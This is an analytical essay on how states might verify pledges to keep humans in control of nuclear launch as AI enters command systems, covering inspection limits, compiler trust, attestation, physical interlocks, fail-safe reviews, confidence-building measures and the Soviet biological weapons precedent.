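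Even if a host hands over a program for inspection, the launch computer may run a different one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets two conditions for checking that a developer oversees an AI model properly: inspectors must know of every running copy, and every known copy must have the promised oversight. Nuclear command systems have backups, some secret and some airborne, so a rival could rarely be sure it knew of every copy.

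A state can solve this problem for its own weapons. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires American officials to confirm that the software in service is identical to the certified version, for example by comparing the two bit by bit. A foreign inspector would need to read the memory of a working launch computer to do the same.

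Testing can reveal an automatic launch function, but it does not solve the problem either, because a failed search does not show that the function is absent. Suppose a program launches missiles automatically only after it receives a secret 64-bit code. There are about 18 billion billion possible codes, and an inspector who tried a million every second would need more than half a million years to try them all. A real trigger would probably respond to something easier to guess, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the capital, but the inspector would still have to simulate the right combination of events with the system in the right mode.

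Engineers can do better with a small program that follows fixed rules. They can prove mathematically, from its code, that no input will make it send a launch order without a signal from a key switch. Computer scientists also call this verification, though it differs from judging whether a state is keeping a treaty. The proof requires the complete code, and it doesn't cover a second program on another machine.

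No one can yet do this for a large learned model, which would remain a black box even to an inspector who had all its internal numbers. The Department of the Air Force requires the source code of its nuclear weapon software to be understandable and easy to audit, and a large model seems unlikely to meet that rule.

How much this obstacle matters depends on what the pledge covers. If it covers only launch, inspectors do not need to predict what a model will recommend, as long as they can show that its output cannot reach the launch circuit. If it also covers warning and advice, they would need to know how the model behaves.

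Inspection also exposes weaknesses. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 negotiations on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides expected some inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, partly because each visit was also a chance to spy. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

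Daley describes a vicious circle that could also occur in negotiations today, in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and its rival then demands more access. He is writing about limits on training AI models, but the fear of spying would be greater for a nuclear command system. An inspector who learned how a bunker authenticates orders, or where its cables run, would know something about how to send it false orders or cut it off. A state that already feared losing its leaders in a first strike might respond by automating more.

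The last obstacle would remain even if inspectors saw everything. They might confirm that an officer must press a button before a launch, but they would not know whether the officer would ever refuse.

American rules show how a design can satisfy the requirement in form. The Department of the Air Force requires two distinct human actions, neither of which can be taken by accident, before software sends the final launch or release signal. It also tells designers to avoid a system that readies a weapon unless an operator flips a switch to stop it, which rules out an on-the-loop arrangement for that step. But software may send the final signal automatically if people took the required actions earlier in the sequence. Software that plans aircraft missions needs no nuclear safety certification, because the rules treat the operator's entry of the target as supplying the human intent. An operator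 who unthinkingly copied a machine's recommended target would satisfy this rule.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a stricter standard for conventional weapons. The commander would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. Few leaders could meet that standard during a missile attack.

### Building the best available scheme

Experts disagree about how much can be verified despite these obstacles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that difficulty checking compliance might make AI agreements infeasible even if states could agree on the rules. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) accept that any software-based military capability is hard to verify, but think several methods could work. Verification is most likely to succeed for a narrow claim. Suppose two governments want to check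 that a declared command post cannot send a launch order unless its officers act by hand.

#### Declared source code

The host would begin by disclosing source code, the text that programmers write. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the code for the subsystem that fires a weapon. The rest of the code would stay closed, and the inspectors would assume that it contained AI. A small program called a checkpoint would control which instructions could pass between the two parts. On a drone, for example, navigation software might send target coordinates through the checkpoint, but not an instruction to fire.

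At a command post, the checkpoint would pass a launch order only if it also received a signal from the officers' keys. Both governments could study its code and try to prove mathematically that it never passes an order without that signal. A successful proof would show that the declared program requires a human signal, but not that every route to the transmitter runs through the checkpoint. Mittelsteadt concedes that existing military systems may be too interconnected to divide in this way, so states might have to introduce checkpoints gradually as they build new systems.

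#### A reproducible build

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which people can barely read. In a reproducible build, each side translates the same source code on its own computers and gets the same machine code, bit for bit. This shows that the host has not added a function during translation, provided both sides can trust the compiler.

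In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why they might not be able to. He altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled this version once, installed it and removed both alterations from the source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program was then clean, but every new compiler the old one produced still contained both alterations.

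Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect people who use untrusted code. If the host supplied the compiler for a reproducible build, the two sides' builds would match, but both could contain the same hidden function.

A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a later countermeasure. Inspectors translate the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, use the result to translate the same source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler. A mismatch would be a warning sign, and a match would clear the suspect compiler unless both compilers contained the same trap. This answers much of Thompson's argument about compilers, but he also warned that a trap hidden in a processor's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect.

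#### A cryptographic fingerprint

Once both sides have agreed on the machine code, they can record its hash, or fingerprint. This is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from the code. In an example from Mittelsteadt, a widely used function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing a single letter would produce a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the string, or write another text that produces the same string.

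An inspector can therefore keep the fingerprint without keeping any secret code. If the fingerprint matches at the next visit, the code the inspector examined has not changed. But a dishonest host could run other code while keeping the approved code in one part of the memory for inspectors to examine.

#### Attestation

Attestation is meant to prevent this by having a device produce a cryptographic report of which software it is running. A security chip inside the launch computer takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key. The random number stops the host from replaying an old answer.

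A valid reply shows that a chip with the right key recorded the approved software when the computer started. The inspector must still assume that nobody has stolen the key or tampered with the chip, that nothing changed the program after it loaded, and that the chip is in the computer that controls the launch, not an identical one.

Neither government would readily trust a chip its rival had built, or install one in its own launch system. Regular reports would also show when the computer was restarting or out of service. Daley warns that even summary reports from AI laboratories could reveal such patterns.

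Attestation has attracted more interest as a way to monitor AI chips in data centres. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations policy brief by scientific advisers, lists hardware attestation as one possible method. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the strictest level of AI auditing is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level combines attestation with short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. Introducing it would be harder in a nuclear command post than in a commercial data centre.

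Two other ideas from Mittelsteadt suit a launch system less well. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, but an ordinary processor can run an automatic trigger that checks three conditions. They could also install a sensor to record the faint radiation a computer gives off, since a change in the pattern might mean that someone had changed the program. Spies can use the same radiation to eavesdrop, so a host country would be unlikely to allow the sensor.

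#### An information barrier

Some details, such as launch codes or the design of communications equipment, would be too secret to show inspectors. An information barrier is inspection equipment that shows the inspector a yes or no while hiding the secret data used to produce that answer. Under New START, covers on re-entry vehicles similarly let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their shape.

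Physicists have developed electronic equipment for checking whether an object is a real warhead. Radiation from a warhead can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from weapons and display only whether it met agreed criteria. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. They built a prototype and rehearsed an inspection, using another radioactive material in place of the weapon. The equipment has worked in demonstrations, but no treaty has yet relied on it to confirm warheads.

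The hardest problem was getting both sides to trust the device. The host wants to be sure that it will not leak secrets, and the inspector that the host has not rigged the answer. The inspector cannot take the device home to examine it, because it has measured something secret. One solution is to build several identical devices to a simple design that both sides know. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes another apart.

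A barrier for software could compare the code in a launch computer with the agreed fingerprint and turn on a green light if they matched. But the device would receive whatever data the host's computer supplied, whereas a warhead's radiation comes from the plutonium itself. The barrier would protect the host's secrets but would not prove that the computer was running the approved code.

#### A physical interlock

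The most convincing step is a physical interlock, a gap in the launch circuit that only a human hand can close. It could consist of two spring-loaded key switches, too far apart for one person to turn both at once. While the gap is open, the order cannot reach the transmitter through that circuit, whatever the software calculates.

An inspector could follow the wires, check that the transmitter stays off until both keys turn, and put tamper-evident seals on the cabinet. To cheat, a host would have to add a motor or a bypass wire, which takes longer than deleting a file and might leave marks. Sampling would therefore become useful again. If a state had many declared posts with interlocks, inspectors could visit some at random and calculate their chance of finding an altered one.

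The interlock cannot rule out a second route to the missiles, and governments might not agree on where to put it. Interlocks in the silos would defeat the purpose of Perimeter, so Russia would almost certainly refuse them. An interlock in Perimeter's bunker would be compatible with outside accounts of its three-officer crew. But it would cover only one of Russia's reserve command posts, and letting American inspectors inside would help the United States plan the decapitation strike that the bunker exists to survive.

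### Claims that inspectors could check

Inspectors could begin with physical checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies on-site inspection of AI facilities as "currently deployable", although such inspection is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspecting nuclear command posts in the same way could support a few narrow claims.

| Claim | How inspectors could check it | What they still would not know |
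|---|---|---|
| A declared command post has a manual interlock | Follow the circuit and watch a test | Whether other posts or routes to the missiles lack one |
| Nobody has altered the interlock since the last visit | Examine the seals and compare photographs | Whether someone has forged a seal |
| The checkpoint holds the declared software | Compare fingerprints on equipment both sides trust | Whether the computer is running that copy |
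| A person ordered a particular test launch | Watch the crew, or check sealed records afterwards | Whether the system has a different mode for war |

For the last claim, governments could adapt a proposal that Gubrud and Altmann made for drones and other remotely controlled weapons. The control console would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The state would keep this record, while a tamper-proof "glass box" with a public design would store only the record's digital fingerprint and the time. If another government later suspected that a machine had made the decision, the state could show the record to an international body, which would check it against the stored fingerprint. If even one bit of the record had been changed, the two would not match. A second box on the weapon would show whether the command came before the shot.

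*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) returned to the idea of secure records for armed drones. Such records would come too late to help after a nuclear attack, and Gubrud and Altmann accepted that strategic weapons might need stronger measures. Records of missile tests and exercises would be more useful. They could show over several years that a crew had acted by hand each time, though a state could reserve its automatic mode for war.

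These checks apply only to sites a state has declared. To look for a hidden command post, inspectors would need the right to demand access elsewhere. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows such "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. A nuclear-armed state would have even stronger reasons to refuse one at a secret bunker.

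An inspected interlock would still make cheating harder. A state that wanted an automatic launch system would have to build and hide a separate route to its missiles, rather than change a setting at the declared post. Mittelsteadt argues that even imperfect verification can deter a state from cheating if it is unsure whether it would get caught.

But inspectors could use an interlock to test only a promise about launching, not the wider pledge of 2022. Even if they traced every wire in the command post, they would not learn how much of a president's advice came from AI.

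## Proposals for reassurance without full inspection

Few governments would let a rival inspect their nuclear command systems, so researchers and former officials have proposed measures that do not require such access. Some would have outsiders monitor something easier to see, such as AI chips. Others would have a state examine its own systems or tell its rivals more about them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, accepts that international limits on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states impose limits on themselves.

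### Monitoring AI chips and data centres

Most of the recent proposals for verifying AI agreements concern the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. States would declare their big data centres, list the chips in them and let monitors check how the chips were used, to show that nobody was secretly training a model above an agreed size.

Monitors would first try to count the chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so sales records and serial numbers can show roughly how many a country has. Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Monitors could then estimate how much computation a site had performed:

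total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a data centre has 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 96 days. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 42 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes, and a state would struggle to hide that much power use.

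To show what the chips had been doing, the developer could save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a random saved copy, repeat the training from there and check whether the result matched the next one. A developer who had secretly trained a different model would have to explain the missing chip time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study, describes six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Engineers had yet to build or test most of the technology.

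Such monitoring could give a rival good evidence about large training runs but almost none about a launch system. An automatic trigger needs no AI chips, and a small learned model would also escape notice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per piece of data for each of the model's internal numbers. A warning model with 100 million internal numbers, trained on two billion pieces of data, would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single chip from the example above could perform in 50 minutes.

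The language models that might advise a president come from large training runs, so monitors at data centres might learn that such a model existed. But a trained model is a file, which a military could copy onto a closed network and run on a small number of chips. A military could also download a model that a company had already released. In either case, monitors could not find out whether the model had been connected to nuclear command without entering the command post.

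### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants each nuclear-armed state to search its own systems for dangerous faults. Sam Nunn, a former US senator and NTI's co-founder, first proposed these fail-safe reviews in March 2020, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. A US law of December 2021 required the defense secretary to charter an independent review, which was finished in 2024. It was the first such review in more than 30 years, NTI writes, and covered all US nuclear systems.

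NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) describes the official scope of the failsafe review as nuclear weapons, the command and communications network, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The review therefore covered stages that a launch-only pledge leaves out. NTI recommended that the reviewers be independent, draw on scientists and private companies as well as government, and be free to propose new spending, changes in procedure and joint steps with other nuclear-armed states.

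In a fail-safe review, reviewers look for ways in which a false warning, a cyberattack or a disobedient crew could lead to nuclear use, and recommend safeguards. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives two traditional examples: a physical switch that prevents detonation even if other safety steps fail, and the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. For AI, reviewers might ask whether a single model interprets both satellite and radar data, or what an officer would see if the model failed. Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

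A rival would learn little directly, because each state reviews itself. The American reviewers briefed Congress, and *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), links to a final report on the subject by the Pentagon's advisory committee. A published report can show a rival what the reviewers examined, but not whether the military fixed the faults they found. Still, the United States is safer if China's warning system is less prone to error, even if no American can confirm the improvement.

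Fail-safe reviews also would not rule out an automatic launch mode that a president had deliberately ordered, because they look for accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Reviewers could even conclude that such a system worked reliably. A review would guard against it only if the review's mandate treated any launch without a new human order as a fault.

Other governments may not want to copy the American review. At a meeting described by NTI (2025), British officials felt strongly that their circumstances were quite different from American ones. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but does not list Russia among the participating countries. The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, runs a project to promote the reviews in Moscow as well as in London, Paris and NATO. Its *Guarding the unthinkable* suggests that Britain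 put the subject on the P5 agenda and that the P3 write a joint paper about it.

In February 2026, a group of 75 senior figures from around the world called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. In their statement, published by the European Leadership Network (2026), they warned that using AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use.

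The idea of a fail-safe review has at least reached people close to the Chinese government. On 9 and 10 November 2026, NTI staff and former senior US officials met Chinese experts and former officials in Beijing for the third such dialogue. The American team included Paul Dean, who made the State Department's public request to China and Russia in 2024 and is now a vice president of NTI. NTI reports that the participants worked on principles for fail-safe reviews, compared views on the nuclear risks AI might create, and discussed how fail-safe practices could adapt. They took part in a personal capacity, so the talks did not commit Beijing to a review.

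### The Brookings proposals

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which proposes limits on military AI. Melanie Sisson, an American researcher at Brookings, wrote it with Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

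AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the experts' concern that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the victim might have only minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered an attack. The system might instead have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of automation.

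The rule on cyberattacks would go beyond the Lima statement, but it would be hard to enforce. Investigators might find an intruder in a command network but be unable to tell whether a person or a program had started the attack, and the accused government could blame a malfunction. A ban on all such intrusions would be easier to check, because any intrusion would break it. However, governments that want to spy on each other's nuclear forces would probably refuse it. As of mid-September, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly endorsed the proposals.

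### SIPRI's recommendations

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argued that governments should go beyond "human in the loop" and set red lines for the amount and types of AI in their nuclear systems. Later that year, Su and colleagues suggested an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. The ban might have to cover every vehicle or missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so that a state could not avoid it by calling its weapon conventional.

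Su and colleagues note that no such system is thought to be in operation yet, so a ban might require states to give up little. But Russia would have to give up Poseidon or argue that it is not autonomous because a human orders its release. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He explained that the military had not fully studied even the AI technologies it was introducing for routine tasks. This suggests he is cautious about the technology rather than permanently opposed to automation.

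Since governments may refuse to give up whole types of weapon, Su and colleagues also consider limits on how military systems behave. They cite two US–Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The 1972 agreement barred ships' crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. A captain could see whether the other side obeyed without knowing anything about its computers.

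A similar rule might keep uncrewed underwater vehicles away from the submarines that states rely on for retaliation. It would avoid the need to inspect software, but enforcing it underwater would be awkward, because a navy that complained about a pursuer might reveal where its submarine had been. The rule also wouldn't cover AI on a distant aircraft or ship that searched sonar data for submarines. Su and colleagues mention an American, British and Australian effort to track Chinese submarines with such software.

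### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021). An American president can adopt them without congressional approval (Lawfare).

Lonergan draws on Cold War measures between Washington and Moscow, but warns that today's geopolitics and the nature of AI create new challenges as well as opportunities. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Each side could check these notices with its satellites, which gave it repeated evidence of whether the other was honest. Satellites cannot detect a rival installing new early-warning software, so a government could report some software changes and hide others.

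The Cold War measures also dealt mainly with equipment that the two governments controlled. Private companies now develop many of the AI models that armed forces use, and a government may have to report a fault in a company's product that it does not fully understand. And a channel between Washington and Beijing would not reassure Moscow.

#### Exchanging definitions and doctrine

Governments could start by comparing what they mean by key terms. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have already written parallel American and Chinese glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the aim was to understand precisely what each side meant when discussing AI and national security. Separate definitions can expose disagreements that a vague compromise would hide. To clarify what "human control" means, officials could ask whether a launch would go ahead if the person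 on duty did nothing.

They could then exchange accounts of who does what before a nuclear decision. India offers a modest precedent. Su and colleagues note that it has publicly described a political council, which alone can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council, which advises. A fuller account might list the stages at which AI is used and name the officer who checks its output.

SIPRI (2026) relied partly on technical journals, media reports and industry sources to compare AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States, because official policy was unclear. If a government published an account of how it used AI in its nuclear forces, rivals could compare it with these sources, though this would not prove the account true. The government might also fear that naming the stages where it used AI would show an attacker where to look for weaknesses.

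#### Incident notices and crisis channels

Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, separate from the general US–China incident channel agreed in September. One country's defensive software might automatically respond to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack. A hotline would let the first government explain, before the second retaliated, that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

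The message would be useful only if someone answered. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who questions the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A message about an AI incident might need an answer within minutes. The two governments could reduce the delay by authorising duty officers in advance to send a short factual notice.

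A government that had attacked deliberately might also claim that its software had malfunctioned, so the claim alone should not change the recipient's mind. To be believed, the sender would also need to make some sacrifice, such as revealing technical evidence about the fault or visibly shutting down the system involved.

#### Shared testing standards

Su and colleagues propose common standards for testing AI before states put it into nuclear systems. They suggest stricter requirements for riskier uses, as in the European Union's AI Act, and a shutdown mechanism. Governments could share test methods without sharing the software. For example, they might agree that a missile-warning program must distinguish rocket launches from a specified range of sunlit clouds, fires and other heat sources. A rival would learn how demanding the test was, but not whether the program had really passed.

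Passing such tests would not show that the whole system was safe. The American command network has more than 200 components, and simple forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If the network had exactly 200 components, all of them necessary, and each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working correctly in a crisis, the chance that every component worked would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Real networks have backups, which help, but their components also interact in ways that separate tests would miss. Shanahan argued in an article for the Arms Control Association that no simulation can capture the entire nuclear command system in a crisis.

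#### Where to begin

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a response to earlier work by Sisson, Xiao argues that any of these measures would require the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Xiao also quotes Sisson's admission that no widely accepted method exists for estimating how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. Without such a method, it is hard to decide which incidents to address first with a hotline or a rule.

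A proposal from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that co-hosts the Brookings dialogue, would begin with the misuse of AI by non-state groups, such as for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both governments want to stop these groups, and discussing them reveals less about either government's forces. But officials could spend years on these shared enemies without discussing the nuclear systems the two countries aim at each other.

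### Turning "human control" into operating rules

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are working on more specific rules. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* promises a set of policy options for preventing the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. A firebreak is meant to stop a mistake in one part of the system from leading to a launch. The three organizations plan to test the proposals in tabletop exercises, first for the United States and then with experts on other nuclear-armed states.

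Kimball has proposed separating early-warning AI from launch authority and building automatic "tripwires" into command systems to block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. A manual interlock could serve the same purpose as the tripwires. Three other kinds of rule would protect the quality of the decision as well as the final authorisation.

#### Independent warning sources

The American practice of confirming an attack with two different kinds of sensor could become a formal condition for warning the president. The rule would also have to forbid using the same AI model to interpret data from both sensors, so that the two sources stay independent.

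Suppose, for example, that each sensor has a one-in-10,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack in any given hour. If the errors are independent, both sensors will do so in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, or once every 11,000 years. Now suppose that a single model interprets both sensors, and that one time in ten when it misreads the first, it makes the same mistake with the second. A false warning that both sensors appear to confirm would then occur about once every 11 years.

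Two separately built models could still share a weakness if they had the same training data, so the rule would need to cover training data and suppliers as well as software. It would also delay or suppress some genuine warnings, since one sensor might fail or an attacker might destroy it. A military could show the president an unconfirmed warning, clearly labeled, but would then depend on the president to treat it cautiously.

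#### Limits on AI-generated options

Kimball would forbid using AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to propose new ones after nuclear weapons had been used. A milder rule might let AI draft options but require officers to prepare at least one without it and to tell the president which options AI had drafted.

New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues against such limits. A president facing a nuclear attack may have only a few minutes and little chance to adapt a prepared plan to the circumstances. An AI tool might estimate the military effects and civilian damage of tailored alternatives more carefully than the president could today. Experienced advisers might do better still with hours or days, but they would not have that time.

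This is the right comparison, but the benefit depends on the estimates being accurate, and the president would have no time to check them. Jensen and colleagues found that models can switch between nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question, which is a reason to doubt the estimates. The military could get some of the benefit more safely by using AI in peacetime to compare the likely damage from existing plans. Staff would then have months to check the results before anyone relied on them.

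#### Protected decision time

A rule could also set a minimum interval between a warning and a launch order. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, warns that people have less time to verify an alert, consult others and decide than at any point since the Cold War. Without a minimum interval, a military could use all the time AI saved to act faster.

The time available for a decision depends on the attack. Suppose the military needs ten minutes to detect and assess a missile and gather the president's advisers, and another seven to transmit an order and launch. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, 13 minutes remain, and a ten-minute protected interval would fit. If a submarine near the coast fires the missile and it arrives in 15 minutes, no time remains. To obey the rule, the president would have to give up launching before the missile landed and rely on the forces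 that survived.

Supporters of prompt launch would object that the delay could invite an attack designed to exploit it. The objection is stronger for land-based missiles than for submarines at sea. Kimball would go further than a timer and have nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That could also give rivals better evidence, because they may be able to see physical changes that make missiles slower to launch, whereas they cannot observe how long a president deliberates.

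For rules whose compliance can't be observed from outside, Kimball wants governments to report regularly to a standing group of experts, describing the AI tools in their command systems and the safeguards around them. Kimball also recommends independent audits in the earlier article on AI and the nuclear balance. A domestic auditor with a security clearance could check far more than a foreign inspector, but a rival government would have to trust the auditor.

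### The proposals compared

The ratings for cost and intrusiveness are rough judgements. The last column gives the positions of governments, not of experts in unofficial talks.

| Proposal | Cost | Intrusiveness | What a rival would learn | Present support among the three governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | High | High for data centres, none for command posts | Whether large training runs match declarations | No joint agreement |
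| Fail-safe reviews | Moderate | Low, because each state reviews itself | Only what the state publishes | The United States has completed one, but China and Russia have made no known commitment |
| Brookings red lines | Low to agree, uncertain to enforce | Low | The stated limits, and some evidence after an intrusion | Washington and Beijing had not endorsed them by mid-September 2026 |
| SIPRI's ban on autonomous nuclear weapons | Low for a state without them, high for Russia if the ban covers Poseidon | Low without inspections | The promise, with little evidence about software | No joint support |
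| Rules of conduct at sea | Low to moderate | Low | Whether visible behaviour follows the rules | Precedents for crewed ships, but no agreement on AI |
| Exchanges of doctrine, definitions and test methods | Low | Low to moderate | Stated policies and standards | General statements, but no agreed definitions |
| Incident notices and crisis channels | Low | Low | The sender's account of an incident | A US–China channel agreed, without Russia |
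| Operating rules for human control | Low for procedures, higher for new equipment | Low at home, high if foreigners audit them | Published rules, and any visible change in readiness | No agreed rules |

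## Why rivals might doubt one another's compliance

Without inspectors in each other's command posts, the three governments would judge one another's compliance with a pledge on human control partly by each one's record on earlier promises. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped write in the early 1970s and was already preparing to break when it signed.

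### A ban without inspections

The United States announced in November 1969 that it would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a worldwide ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to the House of Representatives (Leitenberg, 2014), Moscow opposed the British draft until 1971, then negotiated the final text with Washington. Together they removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

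At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven plants were on standby to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak. Many worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed cures as well as weapons.

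The first public clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed scores of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The following year the United States blamed a biological agent. Soviet officials said people had eaten meat from infected cattle. This was plausible, and some American allies and independent experts thought the US evidence was thin.

Western governments had much better evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg cites Politburo documents proving he knew about it. Kremlin records described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons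 system, 1990* show that officials decided to keep concealing the programme even after Pasechnik defected.

Boris Yeltsin finally admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme that continued until March of that year. In an interview that May, he also confirmed that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992), Yeltsin said that KGB chief Yuri Andropov had told the defence minister to close the laboratories after the accident, but the military had moved the work elsewhere.

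The admission did not end the doubts. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in the autumn of 1992, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. In September 1992, Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to Britain and the United States, but talks on how to do so failed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

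### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, so Zilinskas reconstructs it largely from interviews with scientists from the programme. Many of them credit the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's, and reportedly said that party leaders would refuse money for ten medicines but would fund one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, had to defend the programme against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Both men could argue that the Americans were secretly doing the same work.

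The United States had no secret biological weapons programme, and it had let journalists watch it destroy its weapons. A Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities in August 1972, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the United States had an offensive programme. American agencies had helped spread this story by using a double agent to pass false reports of a secret programme until mid-1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* relates a view that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in such a programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that it did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat.

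The United States therefore kept its promise but failed to convince its rival. A government that kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons could also fail to convince a rival, especially if people in the rival country wanted money for an automatic system. A leader's sincere promise would not prove compliance either, because officials could be deceiving the leader. Leitenberg writes that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

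### Where the comparison fails

An automatic launch system would be easier to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme. A small team could write the software in an ordinary office, and a fault in testing would not kill people in a nearby city. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for more than a decade, so a rival could not count on a defector to reveal a much smaller project.

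But Soviet leaders would have had a reason to keep a promise of human control that they did not have for keeping the ban on biological weapons. They could produce biological weapons and still decide whether to use them, whereas an automatic launch system would have taken the decision to launch away from them, at least once they had switched it on.

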